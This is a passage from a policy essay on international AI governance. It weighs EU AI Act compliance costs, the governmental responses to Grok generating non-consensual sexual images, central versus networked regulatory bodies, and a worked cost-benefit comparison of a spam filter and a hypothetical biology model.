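Direct compliance costs look small for frontier developers. In *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, The Future Society (2023) estimated the cost of meeting the strictest draft rules then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system. The total for the largest models was about €1.4 million on an investment of €2 billion, or 0.07%. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and called its figures back-of-the-envelope calculations, but the true cost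 would have to be many times higher to be a serious burden on such a project.

But its estimate leaves out the cost of delay, which could be much higher. If a new model would earn its developer €200 million a month and the rules delayed its release by a month, the developer would lose about 140 times what it spent on compliance. Society would lose less than that if customers used another model in the meantime, but more if the delay held up something valuable, such as a new medicine.

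There is no good estimate of these losses. Meta's decision is one case, and a company that opposes a law has a reason to blame it. Investment figures do not show how much the Act has reduced investment either. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) quotes estimates of $763 billion of AI investment for the United States and $46 billion for France and Germany together. The Act cannot explain most of that gap, because it entered into force only in August 2024 and its first provisions did not apply until February 2025. Rules might even encourage some investment. Niestadt cites researchers who argue that legal clarity and public trust would help companies adopt AI, and others who expect the Act to slow innovation.

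### Grok and a dozen separate responses

In December 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photos of real people to undress them. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Grok produced thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown, some of whom were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

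Governments reacted within days, each under its own law. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of Musk's social network X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave the company five days to stop. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then stopped Grok from making such images in places where they were illegal.

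National laws did change what the company behind Grok did, so Just Security goes too far in concluding that nobody effectively stopped Grok and that nobody could have without coordination between governments. But blocking Grok in one country only restricts users there. Someone in a country without a ban could still make an image of a woman in Jakarta and send it to people she knew, so Indonesia could not fully protect its citizens alone.

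A common rule would have helped more with images of adults than with images of children. Laws on fake sexual images of adults differ, so a shared ban would have left xAI no country where it could keep offering the feature. Child sexual abuse material is not protected expression anywhere, as Just Security points out, so the problem there was a lack of enforcement.

Europe's experience supports this. Vergnolle argues that the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, should have helped prevent the scandal. The EU has since banned AI systems that undress people in images or generate child sexual abuse material. The ban was part of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force in July 2026, with a grace period for companies (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), and it took effect in December. One of the European Parliament's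 negotiators said the ban provides "the tools to act" when companies fail to deal with such systems (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce those it had. The same question applies to a treaty, which would not have protected anyone if it only repeated an unenforced rule.

Cross-border enforcement can also cause diplomatic disputes. In September 2026 the US Justice Department backed X in court against a €120 million EU fine (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The fine concerned X's misleading blue checkmarks, not Grok, but the department's support for X suggests that the United States might resist a common rule that let foreign regulators punish American companies.

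The Grok images severely harmed the people in them, but xAI ran the system itself and could switch the feature off, and any government could block the service at home. A shared minimum ban and help with enforcement would therefore have been proportionate, without inspectors or joint control of AI. Just Security proposes something close to this, in which national AI institutes would exchange data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours and governments would have to respond as far as their own laws allowed. Faster warnings would have added little here, because the images were public and governments already knew about them. The duty to respond would have mattered more, particularly in countries that did nothing.

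### One central body or a network

Governments that want common rules also have to decide who should make them. In 2023 three founders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. Klein and Patrick (2024) argue in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, that AI is too varied and great-power rivalry too strong for any single body to govern it. They expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks and no central authority. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, scientific panels, development banks and smaller groups of countries.

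Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, welcome this arrangement. They compare it to the internet, where data can take another route when one connection fails. If one forum stalls, others can carry on, and governments can see which approaches work. They admit that the internet is also a warning, because its engineers had to add much of its security and privacy protection later.

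A network can usually start sooner, since a few willing countries can begin without a treaty. In an emergency it may respond more slowly, because each organisation could wait for another to act, as in the earlier example of stolen weights.

Small groups also raise questions of legitimacy. Hoxtell finds reason to doubt how far the Council of Europe's AI convention can represent the world, because China is absent from it and only a narrow range of countries negotiated it. A body open to every country would be more representative, but it would probably have to settle for weaker rules.

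Klein and Patrick worry most about gaps between institutions and about forum shopping, in which a government that dislikes one body's rules turns to another body or sets up its own. They recommend that countries agree on shared principles early and think Britain was right to invite China to the Bletchley summit.

Companies can try to influence either kind of system. A central regulator gives them a single target. In a network, the largest companies can afford to send experts to every meeting, while small companies and poor countries cannot. Kerry and colleagues want wider access to the bodies that write technical standards, which would help those smaller participants, but regulators would still depend on companies for information.

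A central body's mistakes also affect every country. Suppose any regulator has a 10% chance of adopting a badly mistaken rule. A single world regulator would then have a 10% chance of imposing such a rule on every country. With ten independent regulators, the chance that all of them adopt one is 1 in 10 billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65%. Real regulators copy one another, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

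Whether a common standard or a network is better depends on the harm. If a bad rule on AI in hiring hurts people in one country, the other nine can learn from it, so a network is better. If a bad rule on security lets thieves publish a dangerous model's weights, one country's mistake is enough to harm everyone, so the 10% chance of a bad rule under a common standard is much better than the 65% chance under a network. A common standard is therefore most useful for the few dangers where one country's weak rules can put all the others at risk. For most other uses of AI, countries would learn more by trying different rules, as long as they accepted each other's test results where they could.

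### Who might lose from common rules

Critics worry that common rules would protect the companies already in the lead. The Future Society's figures partly support this. Compliance would take 1.34% of the investment in a €61 million model, about 19 times the share for a €2 billion one, because much of the cost is the same whatever the model's size. But 1.34% is unlikely to keep a company that can raise €61 million out of the market. The burden is more serious for small companies whose products count as high-risk. An opinion piece, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, puts the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000. Governments can reduce this burden by simplifying paperwork for small companies and basing strict duties on how dangerous a system is.

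Limits on training are harder to defend against this criticism because they could preserve the leaders' advantage, as could a pacing rule that slowed everyone equally. Letting followers catch up first would be fairer, but more companies would then have dangerous systems. Governments cannot entirely avoid this conflict between fairness and safety.

Another objection is that early standards may become permanent. The EU set duties for high-risk systems before the technical standards for meeting them were ready, and the Commission found that this made compliance more burdensome than expected. The EU corrected the timetable about eight months after the Commission proposed the change, but correcting a treaty would probably take much longer. Negotiators could put technical limits in an annex that expires unless members renew it. That would prevent an outdated limit from lasting for decades, but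 if renewal required every member's consent, any member could end a limit that still worked.

Poorer countries have reason to fear that richer ones would write the rules and keep the best technology. A licensing system might deny them a model that could help their doctors or farmers, even though they had done nothing to create the danger. Fragmentation could also harm them. Meta was willing to keep a model out of the EU, which has about 450 million people, and a company would be even more willing to give up a market of five million that required a separate test. A small country could remove that obstacle by accepting a test done elsewhere. The OECD/WTO study estimates that common safeguards on data would raise GDP by over 4% in low- and lower-middle-income countries, more than twice the world average. Common rules would still leave these countries short of computers and electricity, so a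 fair agreement would also have to give them money or access.

The most difficult objection to strong cooperation is that it could concentrate power. A body that decided who could train the most capable models would have great influence over governments and companies, and the joint laboratory in the CIGI proposal might be the only place with such models. States could reduce the danger by separating the people who test models from those who grant licences, letting courts review decisions, and sharing control among several countries. These measures might not stop a host government from seizing the laboratory or staff from secretly using a model for themselves. The remaining risk is a strong reason to reserve joint control for systems that would be more dangerous in anyone else's hands.

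### A spam filter and a biology model

The balance between these costs depends heavily on the level of risk. According to the law firm CMS, the AI Act places no special duties on spam filters but requires safety assessments, quality management and continuous monitoring for high-risk systems. If a common rule treated a small company's spam filter as high-risk, the company would pay about $460,000 in the first year, based on the highest CEPS figures. If lost emails cost its users $50,000 a year and the rule halved that loss, it would save them $25,000 a year.

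The other system is Lark, the hypothetical biology model from the discussion of risk tiers. Reducing the chance of theft from 10% to 1% cut the yearly risk that someone would use Lark to start an epidemic from about 1 in 7,700 to 1 in 19,000. If the epidemic would do $2 trillion of damage, the better security prevents an expected loss of about $154 million a year. Suppose the security costs $50 million, and the tests and paperwork cost what The Future Society estimated for the largest models.

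| Effect in the first year | Spam filter | Lark |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented worldwide | $25,000 | $154 million |
| Tests and paperwork | $460,000 | $1.6 million |
| Extra security | None | $50 million |
| Result before counting any delay | Loss of $435,000 | Gain of about $102 million |

The spam filter does not need a strict common rule. Its harm falls mostly on its users, who can switch to another filter, and that harm would have to be 18 times greater to justify the cost of such a rule. This agrees with the race models in which outside rules make everyone worse off when the risk is low. Governments could still cooperate to remove duplicate rules. If 20 countries each required a separate set of technical documents costing €25,000, the company would pay €500,000. It would save €475,000 if they all accepted the same set.

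Better security for a model like Lark is worth the expense, but it may require an agreement between states. Suppose three countries each have a developer with such a model, and each country would suffer a quarter of the damage from an epidemic. If one country requires better security on its own, it pays about $52 million and prevents only about $38 million of expected losses at home, so it has no financial reason to act alone. If all three require it, each still pays about $52 million but avoids about $115 million of expected losses.

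For Lark, the cost of tests and paperwork hardly matters, since it could be 60 times higher and there would still be no net loss. The probability of an epidemic matters far more. If that probability were a tenth as high, better security would prevent only about $15 million of expected losses, much less than it cost. If an epidemic would do $20 trillion of damage instead of $2 trillion, the benefit would rise to about $1.5 billion.

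Delay matters just as much. If each month without Lark cost the world $100 million in lost research, a one-month delay would use up almost the whole gain at $2 trillion of damage. At $20 trillion, the rule would still be worthwhile after a delay of more than a year. Separate national reviews could easily cause such delays. If 20 countries reviewed Lark one after another, taking a month each, the last would wait 20 months. The published estimates mostly cover compliance costs, which have little effect on the result for a system like Lark. The chance of catastrophe and the value of what a delay would hold back matter most, and there is no good estimate of either.
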